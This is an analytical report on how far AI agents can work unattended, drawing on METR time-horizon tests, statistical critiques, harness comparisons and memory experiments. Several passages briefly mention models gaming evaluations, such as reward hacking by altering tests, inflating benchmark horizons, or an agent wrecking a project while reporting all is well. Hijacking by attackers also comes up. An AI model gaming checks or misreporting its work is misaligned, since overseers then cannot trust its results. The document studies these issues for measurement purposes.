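### What a more reliable model would change

Taken at face value, the reasons differ in how well they would survive a much more reliable model.

| Stated reason for limiting agents | Would a more reliable model remove it? |
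|---|---|
| Errors increase on complex tasks | Yes |
| Answers vary from one run to the next | Yes, where the variation affects the result |
| The agent doesn't notice when it is stuck | Yes |
| The company or doctor is liable for mistakes | Partly |
| Each step takes time and money | Partly, through fewer retries |
| Nobody has a quick way to check the output | No, though checking would matter less |
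| An attacker could hijack the agent | No, unless the model was also harder to trick |
| The work runs through old software and several offices | Mostly no |
| The law requires that people can oversee and stop it | No |
| Users want to make some choices themselves | No |

The cost of liability depends on how often things go wrong, so a company that cites liability may be citing reliability indirectly. Suppose an agent makes a $50,000 mistake once in every 1,000 runs. The expected cost is $50 a run, so it is worth paying someone $5 to check each run if the checks catch more than a tenth of the mistakes. If a better model makes the same mistake once in 100,000 runs, the expected cost falls to 50 cents a run, and the $5 check costs more than it could save. A doctor whom the law holds personally responsible has less freedom to stop checking on that basis.

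If reliability were solved and nothing else changed, the remaining reasons for limiting agents would mostly be about permission. Fear of hijacking is a good reason to keep an agent from sending money, but a much weaker reason to make it wait for a prompt before it reads a calendar. Oversight rules call for a stop button, which works just as well on an agent started by a timer. Agents would probably start themselves and work for a long time, but still ask before doing anything hard to undo. OpenAI's dots and Claude Duet already look something like this.

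People also have to notice that an agent has become more reliable before they relax its limits. Three-quarters of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no formal set of test tasks with known answers, and relied on user feedback, live comparisons between versions and expert judgment. Software teams can often run a test suite within minutes, but the team with the insurance agent may learn of a mistake only when a payment fails or a patient's approval is delayed. If that team switched to a model that made a tenth as many errors, it could take months to find out, and would probably keep an unnecessary step limit until then.

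## Tests of how long a task models can complete

Many teams limit their agents because they doubt the agents' reliability, but few have measured how far a model can get by itself. Capability tests measure this by giving a model a task without help and recording whether it succeeds. The best known of these tests, introduced in METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR had noticed that agents often seemed to have the skills for each step but struggled to string many steps together. That difficulty is roughly the capability explanation for short sessions, and the time horizon tracks how quickly models are overcoming it.

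### From timed tasks to one number

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), sets out the mathematics behind it.

1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has full instructions and a program that scores the result.
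2. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, typically with about four attempts per task. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a human time of two hours.
3. Staff try the model on a small practice set, choose a harness for it and fix failures that have nothing to do with its ability.
4. They run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger set, up to a limit on time and tokens. They also look for runs in which it got a pass by cheating.
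5. They fit a logistic curve, log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t, where p is the chance of success on a task with human time t. A better model has a higher α. The value of β gives how sharply success drops each time the task doubles in length.
6. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses one half. At that point the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

The time horizon measures how difficult a task a model can complete, not how long it can run. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A much worse model could run for a whole weekend without achieving anything.

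### About a week of work

Models have repeatedly become too capable for the test tasks to measure reliably. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729 minutes. The suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the rest. By March, Ajeya Cotra of METR was reporting a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

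On November 20, 2026, METR published results from a new suite of tasks that would take people far longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal credits the figures to The Information.

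A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold a year. At the seven-month doubling time that METR originally found for 2019 to 2025, it grows a little over threefold. In January, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. If a work week is 40 hours, the models reached that higher figure before the end of November.

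Faisal reports that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so nobody has timed a person doing most of the week-long tasks. People often misjudge how long a big software project will take, and a systematic error in these estimates would shift the horizons of all the strongest models in the same direction.

### Work that a program can't score

The new suite also includes tasks that require judgment. In one, METR had models design new evaluations of AI systems, which its researchers then scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

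Models are also getting better at hard-to-verify work such as designing evaluations. METR rated models "clearly below the bar" at this a year ago, and now rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". But there are few tasks of this kind, and METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on hard-to-verify work will remain difficult to establish. METR can run a scoring program thousands of times on a coding task, but a researcher has to read a proposed evaluation and decide whether it would be worth running.

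One likely reason for the difference is how companies train models. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer quickly, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the recent acceleration in AI progress was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

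Always-on agents also need judgment, but METR's results are only limited evidence of how good theirs would be. A model that is very bad at an expert researcher's job, such as designing an evaluation METR would want to use, could still be good at deciding whether an email can wait until morning, which doesn't take that expertise.

### What the statistical criticisms change

Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's results for 26 models on the 228-task suite. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a person makes it harder for AI by the same amount. When they let the data determine the relationship instead, they found that difficulty for the models barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on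 METR's chart.

In *General capability* (August 2026), Gregory Lewis makes a more general version of this complaint. He argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like a thermometer's, so nobody can tell from a chart whether one improvement was bigger than another. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch is an example of this problem.

However, the revised estimates differ most for six older models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and the methods nearly agree for the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated an ability score for each model that they did not convert into human time. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly. METR's chart may therefore be a good guide to which models are better, and by roughly how much, even where its units of minutes and hours are misleading.

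The human completion times are another weak point. METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. For the rest, it counted only successful attempts and treated their average as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a forum post from November 29, allowed for these uncertainties. Including failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that some professionals fail. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

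The doubling time changed much less, by under 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. The growth rate would change if the errors were larger for long tasks than for short ones. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such error, which would arise if METR had given the harder tasks to better engineers.

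The choice of tasks also affects the trend. When METR enlarged its suite in January, its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55%, its estimate for an early GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. *How to game the METR plot*, a 2025 forum post, points out that the original suite had very few tasks in some ranges of length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed every task between two and four hours long, but that range may have had only six samples, mostly from cybersecurity contests. A developer could therefore raise a model's time horizon by training it on such contests, without making it much better at anything else.

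None of these criticisms undermines the finding that horizons have grown rapidly. Nguyen and Fithian say explicitly that they do not challenge it, and their method does not use the models' release dates. But they warn that the relationship between human time and difficulty may be different for tasks that take a week or a month. There could be another range where difficulty barely rises with human time, and horizons would then grow quickly while the models improved only a little.

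### How reliable the agent has to be

A 50% success rate is a low standard for an agent that nobody is watching. METR also publishes 80% horizons, but not 99% horizons, which would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and would depend heavily on a few tasks that might be broken.

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord suggested a rough approximation, which assumes that an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. The chance of success then declines exponentially as tasks get longer, with a half-life equal to the 50% horizon. If that horizon is *h*, the agent completes a task of length *t* with probability 2^(−t/h). The table gives the longest task an agent could do at various levels of reliability if this assumption held exactly.

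| 50% horizon | 80% success | 90% success | 99% success | 99.9% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 1.6 hours | 46 minutes | 4 minutes | 26 seconds |
| 16 hours | 5.2 hours | 2.4 hours | 14 minutes | 1.4 minutes |
| 40 hours | 12.9 hours | 6.1 hours | 35 minutes | 3.5 minutes |

This calculation suggests that whether there is a "deployment overhang", as Anthropic calls it, depends on how reliable the user needs the agent to be. Anthropic compared a horizon of nearly five hours with Claude Code turns of about 42 minutes. Those are different kinds of time, but if the work in such a turn would also take a person 42 minutes, the formula gives a 91% chance of success. A programmer who is going to run the tests anyway might be happy with 91% and could sensibly hand over longer jobs, so for that programmer there is an overhang. For someone who needs 99%, the formula limits tasks to about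 four minutes, so a 42-minute task is ten times too long and gives the model more autonomy than it can handle.

The required reliability depends on how much harm a mistake does and how easily someone can catch it. This requirement varies far more between jobs than between models. So whether today's models have an overhang depends on the job, even if everyone agrees on the test results.

### Where the half-life formula fails

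Ord's formula implies that the 80% horizon should be about 32% of the 50% horizon, but METR's published 80% horizons are shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR gave GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, whereas the formula predicts 44 minutes at 80%. For the older o3, METR gave 92 minutes at 50% and 20 minutes at 80%, whereas the formula predicts 30 minutes at 80%.

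The mismatch was larger for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's estimates in February 2026 were 14.5 hours at 50% and about an hour at 80%, compared with the 4 hours 40 minutes the formula predicts. METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March, so both estimates are rough, but the gap is large.

The formula goes wrong because tasks of the same length are not equally hard for a model. METR found that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If mistakes occurred at random at a constant rate, nearly all of these tasks would have had mixed results. A model that lacks a skill will fail even a short task that requires it, which lowers its success rate on short tasks. It will also complete some very long tasks that suit it.

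METR's logistic curve allows for this better. Fitted through both of GPT-5's published horizons, the curve puts its 99% horizon at about half a minute, while the half-life formula gives two minutes. If a model with a five-hour horizon had an equally steep curve, it would complete 42-minute tasks about 83% of the time and have a 99% horizon of about one minute, compared with 91% and four minutes under the half-life formula. The half-life figures are therefore probably optimistic for jobs that need high reliability. The logistic estimate at 99% is not trustworthy either, because it extends the curve well beyond the tasks that METR could measure accurately.

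The same pattern limits what a harness can achieve by retrying. Suppose a harness can recognize a correct result and gives the model three attempts at a two-hour task. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one would succeed 87.5% of the time. But if the model always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third, and has a 50% chance per attempt on the rest, three attempts succeed on only 62.5% of tasks, and unlimited attempts would succeed on at most two-thirds. Nguyen and Fithian found this pattern throughout METR's data. All of a given model's runs on a given task had the same result 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

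A company could stop checking the tasks that the model always completes, but identifying them takes more than six runs. A model with a 90% chance of completing a task will pass six out of six runs more than half the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). If the company then left it unsupervised, the model would still fail about one attempt in ten.

Models may become highly reliable fairly soon if current trends continue. METR finds very similar trends for the 50% and 80% horizons and expects the same at higher success rates. A model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes under the half-life formula, or about 9 minutes if its curve is as steep as GPT-5's. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon would reach an eight-hour workday in about 14 months under the formula, or 21 months with GPT-5's curve. These estimates apply to tasks like METR's, and reliability in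 real jobs may well lag behind.

### Tidy tasks and real work

Time horizons can understate what a model can do, because the testers may not find the best harness and prompts. METR usually spends only one or two weeks on an evaluation, and it has seen some models' results shift a little when it changed the harness. The limits on time and tokens could also cut off a run that would have succeeded, although METR checks for this.

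There are stronger reasons to think that these tests overstate capability, at least for ordinary work. METR chooses tasks that are self-contained, well specified and easy to score automatically. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on a scoring program. Code can pass every test and still be hard to maintain. A model may also get a passing score without doing the task, for example by altering the tests, which is called reward hacking. METR searches for such runs and has several people review the suspicious ones, but it can correct only the cases it finds.

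Records from inside AI companies suggest a large gap between models' test results and their performance on real work. A model with a 40-hour horizon should complete roughly 90% of three-hour tasks on either of the curves above, but OpenAI's agents completed only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October. Some agents may not have been running on OpenAI's best model, and some people may have stepped in when they didn't need to, but these factors seem unlikely to explain the whole difference. OpenAI reported in November that its models do less well on work that employees assign than on METR's original tasks.

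In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the author and investor Ramez Naam estimated METR-style horizons from models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. He compared them with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the companies' own work. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real-work horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives those real-work horizons as an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google.

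80% horizons are an unreliable way to compare tidy tasks with untidy ones, because some requests from colleagues are impossible, for instance when the data they refer to no longer exists. Suppose 15% of tasks are like this. To succeed 80% of the time overall, an agent then has to succeed on 94% of the possible ones, and under the half-life formula this alone cuts its 80% horizon by almost three-quarters. If more than 20% were impossible, even a perfect agent would have no 80% horizon. Naam discusses impossible tasks among the objections to his argument. The gap is still real, because an unattended agent will also get impossible requests and has to handle them sensibly, but the ratios of 33 and 41 are poor estimates of how much METR exaggerates the models' skill.

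*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a smaller test, in which Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its staff's work. None of the six, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's own index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Prior context explains part of this. The people METR times have never seen the project before, so its two-hour tasks are closer to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who has worked on the same code for three years might need 20 minutes. An agent that matches the freelancer is well behind the employee it is supposed to help, unless its harness can supply what the employee knows. METR's tasks also leave out the other people involved in most jobs, who change their minds, forget to reply and disagree about what they asked for.

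These tests don't measure how much harm a failure does. METR records the same failure whether the agent gives up and explains why or wrecks the project and reports that all is well. A user would much prefer the first agent. Two models with the same time horizon could therefore deserve very different permissions.

It is also unclear how much a long horizon matters for an always-on agent. METR doesn't count 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a 1,000-hour task, because someone could divide them among 1,000 people. A month of looking after an inbox is mostly a series of small jobs like these. A model with a one-hour horizon might have enough skill for nearly all of them, but it would need to be very reliable at each one. If it did 20 jobs a day and got each one right 99% of the time, it would make at least one mistake on about 18% of days. Some of the work does depend on what happened earlier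 in the month, such as keeping track of what the owner has promised to whom, and no set of separate tests measures that.

Finally, the model never chooses the task in these tests. Every run begins with written instructions, much as an ordinary session begins with a person's message. Even a time horizon of a year would not show whether a model could find something worth doing without instructions.

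## Experiments that keep the model and change the software

A time horizon is a result for one model in one harness, and a better harness might let the same model do much more. Several groups tested this in 2026 by running the same model on the same tasks in different software. Their results ranged from no detectable difference to a gap of 28 percentage points.

### Claude Code and Codex against METR's own harnesses

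Some readers of METR's results suspected that models would do much better in Claude Code and Codex, because so much work has gone into making those products good at software engineering. In February 2026, METR tested this with two models it had already measured in its own harnesses.

Claude Opus 4.5 had used ReAct, a simple loop in which the agent takes an action, sees the result and takes another. GPT-5 had used Triframe. Before each step in Triframe, an advisor (another call to a model) suggests a strategy, several actors propose actions, and several raters compare the proposals. The harness then carries out the highest-rated action. METR now ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. Both products have much longer prompts than METR's harnesses, including instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks, and each product's maker has tuned it for its own models.

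Neither commercial harness was significantly better. METR used a bootstrap, which resamples the data at random many times and recalculates the result each time. Claude Code gave the longer time horizon in 50.7% of these samples, and Codex did in 14.5%. GPT-5 may therefore have done slightly better in Triframe than in Codex, but the difference could easily be chance.

This doesn't establish that the harnesses are equally good. METR's estimates for single models are very uncertain, and it could have missed a moderate improvement. METR also considered its setup for the commercial harnesses a little rough, and thought extra prompting against giving up early might help them. It ruled out one likely problem by giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code, which barely changed the result. Earlier checks with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also found no major improvements.

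METR also noticed that GPT-5 in Codex sometimes addressed a user who was not there, as if it were in a session. At the end of many runs it wrote a short report with offers such as "If you want, I can also commit these changes to git." Such an offer makes sense when a programmer is reading, but in an unattended run nobody will reply, so the agent never does what it offered. METR suggested that the lack of dialogue might have put the model in an unfamiliar situation, but doesn't report whether this behavior made GPT-5 fail any tasks.

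METR was not very surprised by the overall result, since people mostly use Claude Code and Codex interactively and often check on the work. Some of the engineering in these products presumably makes the agent easier to supervise, which doesn't help when it runs unsupervised.

### Running the same thing twice

An agent can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next with nothing changed, and comparisons of harnesses often ignore this. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) reran the same model in the same harness and used the difference between the two runs as a baseline for judging differences between harnesses. They tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line. Most of the runs used SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the SWE-bench bugs.

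On the 45 hardest bugs, switching the harness changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same share as running the same harness again. Switching the model changed the outcome of 26%.

Claude Opus 5.5 was the strongest model that Liu and Han ran in all three harnesses. It fixed 36 or 37 of the 45 bugs using Claude Code, depending on the run, 37 using mini-SWE-agent and 38 using OpenCode. Liu and Han also altered Claude Code while running the slightly older Opus 5. Removing the file-editing tools, removing the command line and reverting to a year-old release each changed the total by at most one bug. To fix a bug in an existing project, a recent model seems to need little more from its harness than a way to read and change files.

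There were exceptions with weaker models. On a larger set of mostly easier bugs, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it didn't prompt the model to continue when a response hit the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hardest bugs. Results from one of these models would therefore mislead a developer choosing a harness for the other.

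In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) got a similar average result on private tasks that the models could not have seen in training. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of 80 tasks in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in a neutral one that works with any company's models. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in the neutral one.

### A gap of 28 points on general tasks

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found much larger differences. GAIA is a benchmark of questions for a general assistant, which an agent typically answers by searching the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Starace used 53 questions from its easiest level and 86 from the next, and planned three attempts at each question for every combination of model and harness. The five models were Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. There were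 three harnesses:

- ReAct, the simple loop.
- Planner-actor-rater, in which the model plans the work, carries out each part, and then reviews the progress, playing a separate role each time.
- Planner-then-executor, in which the model writes a complete plan without any tools and then starts afresh with the plan and the tools.

The biggest gap between harnesses was 28 percentage points, for Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. It got 84% right with planner-actor-rater and 56% with ReAct. For GPT-5.5 on the same questions, the best and worst harnesses were six points apart.

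Starace predicted, before collecting the data, that stronger models would depend less on the harness. This held for the Claude models on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst harness fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the strongest Claude model, depended on its harness the most. If that result is right, the capability that a poor harness hides will not necessarily shrink as models improve.

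The study has several flaws, and some of them bear directly on the 28 points.

ReAct had a web browser that it had to operate page by page, while the other two harnesses had a search tool and a text editor. The 28-point gap between ReAct and planner-actor-rater could therefore come from the planning, the tools or both. The two planning harnesses, which had the same tools, helped Opus by nearly the same amount in Starace's statistical model, so the difference in tools could well be a cause of the gap.

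Half of the 30 combinations of model, harness and level were incomplete, mostly because of an error in Anthropic's web service. The 28-point figure leaves out the runs that this error spoiled. If they count as failures, the gap for Opus is 14 points. The true gap is probably between the two figures, unless the error affected unusually hard or easy questions.

Starace also switched off every model's reasoning mode to save money, although the original plan was to have it on. A model that can't reason before it acts may gain more from a harness that makes it write a plan. Liu and Han saw something like this when they switched off reasoning for one small Qwen model. Its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent and rose slightly in the two fuller harnesses, though they tested it on only 45 tasks.

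### When the harness explains more than the model

The boldest claim for harnesses comes from *Just a Wrapper?* (2026), in which Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analyzed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. This public leaderboard records the accuracy and cost of 18 models on eight benchmarks, many of them in more than one harness. In some cases, a model reached the same accuracy in one harness for about one-hundredth of what it cost in another. They estimate that the price of a given level of performance usually falls about tenfold a year, so the best change of harness cut costs by about as much as two years of progress.

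They also compared how much models and harnesses mattered to accuracy. They first predicted each score from the benchmark and the price of the run, which accounted for about half of the variation in scores. Adding the identity of the harness improved the predictions more than adding the identity of the model.

This doesn't mean that harnesses matter more than models in general, for several reasons:

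- The comparison depends on the baseline. Most of the harnesses were specialists built for one benchmark, and Gundlach and colleagues compared them with a single general-purpose harness, in which the model has to write Python code for every action, even a web search. A better general-purpose harness would have made the specialists look less impressive.
- Specialist harnesses may fit their own benchmark too closely. Most appear on only one benchmark, so there is no way to tell from these data whether they would help elsewhere.
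- The models were all at or near the frontier when they came out. Adding some much weaker ones would increase the share of the variation that models explain, without any harness getting worse.

The factor of 100 is also a difference in price. A harness that does the same work for a hundredth of the price weakens one reason for keeping sessions short, because it is cheaper to leave the agent running, but it does not make the agent more able to work alone.

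### Why the results differ

The type of task explains part of the difference. Most of the studies that found little effect used programming tasks, where a command line gives the model almost everything it needs. GAIA questions depend on web pages and documents, so the harness's tools for opening them matter more. Even within programming, the effect can change direction. In Arjmandi's study, Anthropic's harness did 9 points worse than the neutral one on 61 tasks from real projects but almost 24 points better on 19 contest problems, and the two effects nearly canceled out overall. Arjmandi found this pattern only after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested again with more contest problems.

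The baseline matters at least as much. METR compared commercial products with harnesses that already worked well, so there was little room for improvement. By contrast, Liu and Han cite an experiment in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Improving a decent harness may therefore add almost nothing, even though fixing a broken one can add 50 points.

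A harness also matters more when the model runs short of space in its context window. Sydney Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, gave a model a window of 20,480 tokens and compared two versions of one harness. One kept the whole conversation, while the other shortened old tool results as the window filled and responded when the agent was repeating itself or stuck. The second version raised the number of bugs fixed from 43 to 72 out of 169 and helped three other models too. Current models have windows many times larger, so a short bug fix is unlikely to fill them. An agent that works for weeks will eventually fill any window, so this result is more relevant to always-on agents than the ties on short tasks are.

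### Models trained inside a harness

Companies can train a model in the same harness that customers will use. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic could use reinforcement learning to train Claude inside Claude Code while adjusting Claude Code to suit Claude. Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on one of the benchmarks, but Gundlach and colleagues could not establish that joint training was the reason. METR, Arjmandi, and Liu and Han all found no clear advantage, on average, from running frontier models in their makers' harnesses.

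Changing the harness has a large effect on smaller open models. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) took models that other groups had trained on recordings of an agent working in the OpenHands harness, and ran them in three other harnesses. The table shows the percentage of SWE-bench Verified bugs fixed by two of these models and by the models they started from.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
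|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B before this training | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| The same model trained in OpenHands (Nebius) | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3-32B before this training | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| The same model trained in OpenHands (SWE-Lego) | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |

The Nebius model scored 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. The SWE-Lego model did worst in OpenCode because it wrote its tool requests in a format that OpenCode couldn't read. Apart from that case, both trained models did better in every harness than the models they started from. The training taught the models some general skill, along with habits that didn't carry over to other harnesses.

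Other groups have found the same thing. In *Orchard* (2026), models scored between 53.5% and 57.9% in the harness they had trained in and between 19.0% and 28.0% in a different one. *CoTrace* (2026) describes a model that fixed 35.0% of bugs in a harness its developers had evolved alongside it and 24.7% in an outside one. The model ended 155 attempts without submitting a fix in the outside harness, compared with 64 in its own. So at least part of the drop came from failing to submit an answer, which is weak evidence of how well the model can fix bugs.

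Joint training complicates these experiments. A model trained on millions of sessions in which a person asks for something, reads the answer and replies may do badly in a harness with a timer and no user. It may lack the ability, or it may keep ending its turn and waiting for a reply, as GPT-5 did in Codex. A little training in the new harness might fix the second problem, so an experiment that changes only the software can underestimate what the same model could do with that training.

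### Giving a model its own past

Harnesses can also save an agent's experience from one task for use in later ones. Patel's objection that models do not learn on the job would matter less if this made a fixed model better at those later tasks. Researchers test this by running a series of tasks twice, keeping the agent's history in one run and wiping it after each task in the other.

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, built tasks on which experience should help. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic column names, and halfway through, the database changes, making some of what the agent has learned out of date. Each agent's score was the share of the possible improvement over a run without memory that it achieved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best when the harness kept the whole history in the prompt, but still scored only 25.4%.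 The same model with a notepad that it had to update itself scored 18.2%. ACE, a system designed to manage memory, scored 8.6% and cost the most to run. Agents often stuck to a wrong early belief even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

Experience can also go into the model's weights. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, with successful past attempts added to the prompt, with its weights updated by reinforcement learning after each round of attempts, and with both. The table gives the success rate on tasks the agent had not tried before.

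| Tasks | No memory | Weight updates | Past attempts in the prompt | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs in one project | 13.4% | 21.8% | 33.4% | 37.6% |
| Managing files with apps | 57.7% | 61.3% | 78.2% | 74.5% |
| Measuring things in a simulated laboratory | 15.6% | 31.8% | 53.2% | 58.1% |
| Correcting database queries | 28.5% | 33.1% | 32.7% | 36.3% |
| Average | 28.8% | 37.0% | 49.4% | 51.6% |

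Putting past attempts in the prompt helped much more than training did, and it needs no access to the weights, so a product team could do it. That favors the design explanation, but the conditions were easier than those agents usually face. The agent made 16 attempts in each round and learned the result of each. An agent handling someone's email usually gets one attempt and may never learn whether its reply was good.

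Stored text doesn't always help, either. *No Time Like the Present* (2026) reports that adding a summary to the prompt of the same Qwen model lowered its success rate from 51.4% to 49.3%. In longer runs, newer material crowded out the summary and the agent got stuck in the same ways again.

### Stronger models gain speed more than accuracy

The gains look smaller for frontier models on ordinary work. In *No Reset*, Froger, Bettini and colleagues (2026) removed the reset between tasks in two existing benchmarks. Agents worked through up to 20 tasks on a simulated smartphone, or up to 40 software problems, in one continuous session. The harness compacted the history when necessary.

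Persistence did not make the agents more successful. On average, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored within two points of their results with resets, and DeepSeek V4 Pro lost 5.9 points. But all three did the work with 20% to 60% less output, because they reused scripts and what they already knew about the project.

It also made them less consistent from one run to the next, and an unattended agent needs that consistency. On the software problems, GPT-5.4's average score barely changed, but the share of problems it solved in all three runs fell by 7.6 points.

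Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, found a similar pattern when five frontier agents built machine-learning models, typically with 30 minutes for each task. A quarter of the way through, agents that kept their history led by an average of 24 points on a 100-point scale. By the deadline, the agents that started from nothing had nearly caught up, trailing by 1.2 points. Only Sonnet 4.6 still had a substantial advantage from keeping its history, at 7.6 points.

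Qin and colleagues then tested whether the content of the memories mattered. They gave fresh agents notes from either related or unrelated earlier tasks. For Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both kinds of note improved the final result by about the same amount. The benefit may have come partly from general advice on how to run experiments, which a developer could put in the prompt without any memory system.

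These results fit with the larger gains for the small Qwen model, which failed most tasks without help and so had a lot to learn from a worked example. Opus 4.6 can often work out the layout of an unfamiliar project within minutes, so remembering it mainly saves those minutes. Memory would presumably matter more for facts that no model can work out, such as what a client agreed to on the phone, but none of these benchmarks includes many such facts.

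### Old shortcuts in new tasks

Carrying experience forward can also make an agent careless. In one of Froger and colleagues' runs, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. The script stayed on disk, and the agent reused it in later tasks without checking whether 130 was enough. Across the three frontier models, runs that used scripts with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for runs whose scripts checked that they had fetched everything.

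Mirtaheri and colleagues saw the small Qwen model do something similar with databases. As past attempts built up in its prompt, it increasingly submitted queries without testing them first. Adding weight updates brought back much of the checking, because the updates rewarded attempts that worked.

Froger and colleagues tested a larger context window on the software problems, letting the models keep up to 900,000 tokens of raw history. All three did worse than with a smaller window and regular summaries. Opus 4.6 scored 7.1 points lower, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 15.1 points lower.

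Training did help Muse Glimmer-30B, a small model from Meta, which initially solved 45.8% of the software problems with resets and only 25.6% without them. Froger and colleagues trained it on sequences of smartphone tasks, each of which began with a long history that included many failures. Afterward it solved 42.0% of the software problems without resets, although it had not been trained on any. Its score with resets hardly changed. Training on the same smartphone tasks one at a time did not produce this improvement.

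A harness can give an agent a record of its past, but the model has to distinguish the reliable parts from the unreliable ones, which is a separate skill from solving the task. This gives the capability explanation only limited support, because Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 already had enough of the skill to avoid losing accuracy on average, and the small model acquired much of it from a modest amount of extra training.

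### What the experiments hold fixed

These experiments vary persistence and, to a lesser extent, duration, but rarely the other two parts of autonomy, initiation and permission. Every run begins when the software gives the agent a task that a person has already chosen. No agent had to notice that something needed doing, and none lost points for interrupting someone unnecessarily. Tests of these abilities are harder to build because a benchmark needs a correct answer, and it is often unclear what an agent should have done on an uneventful day.

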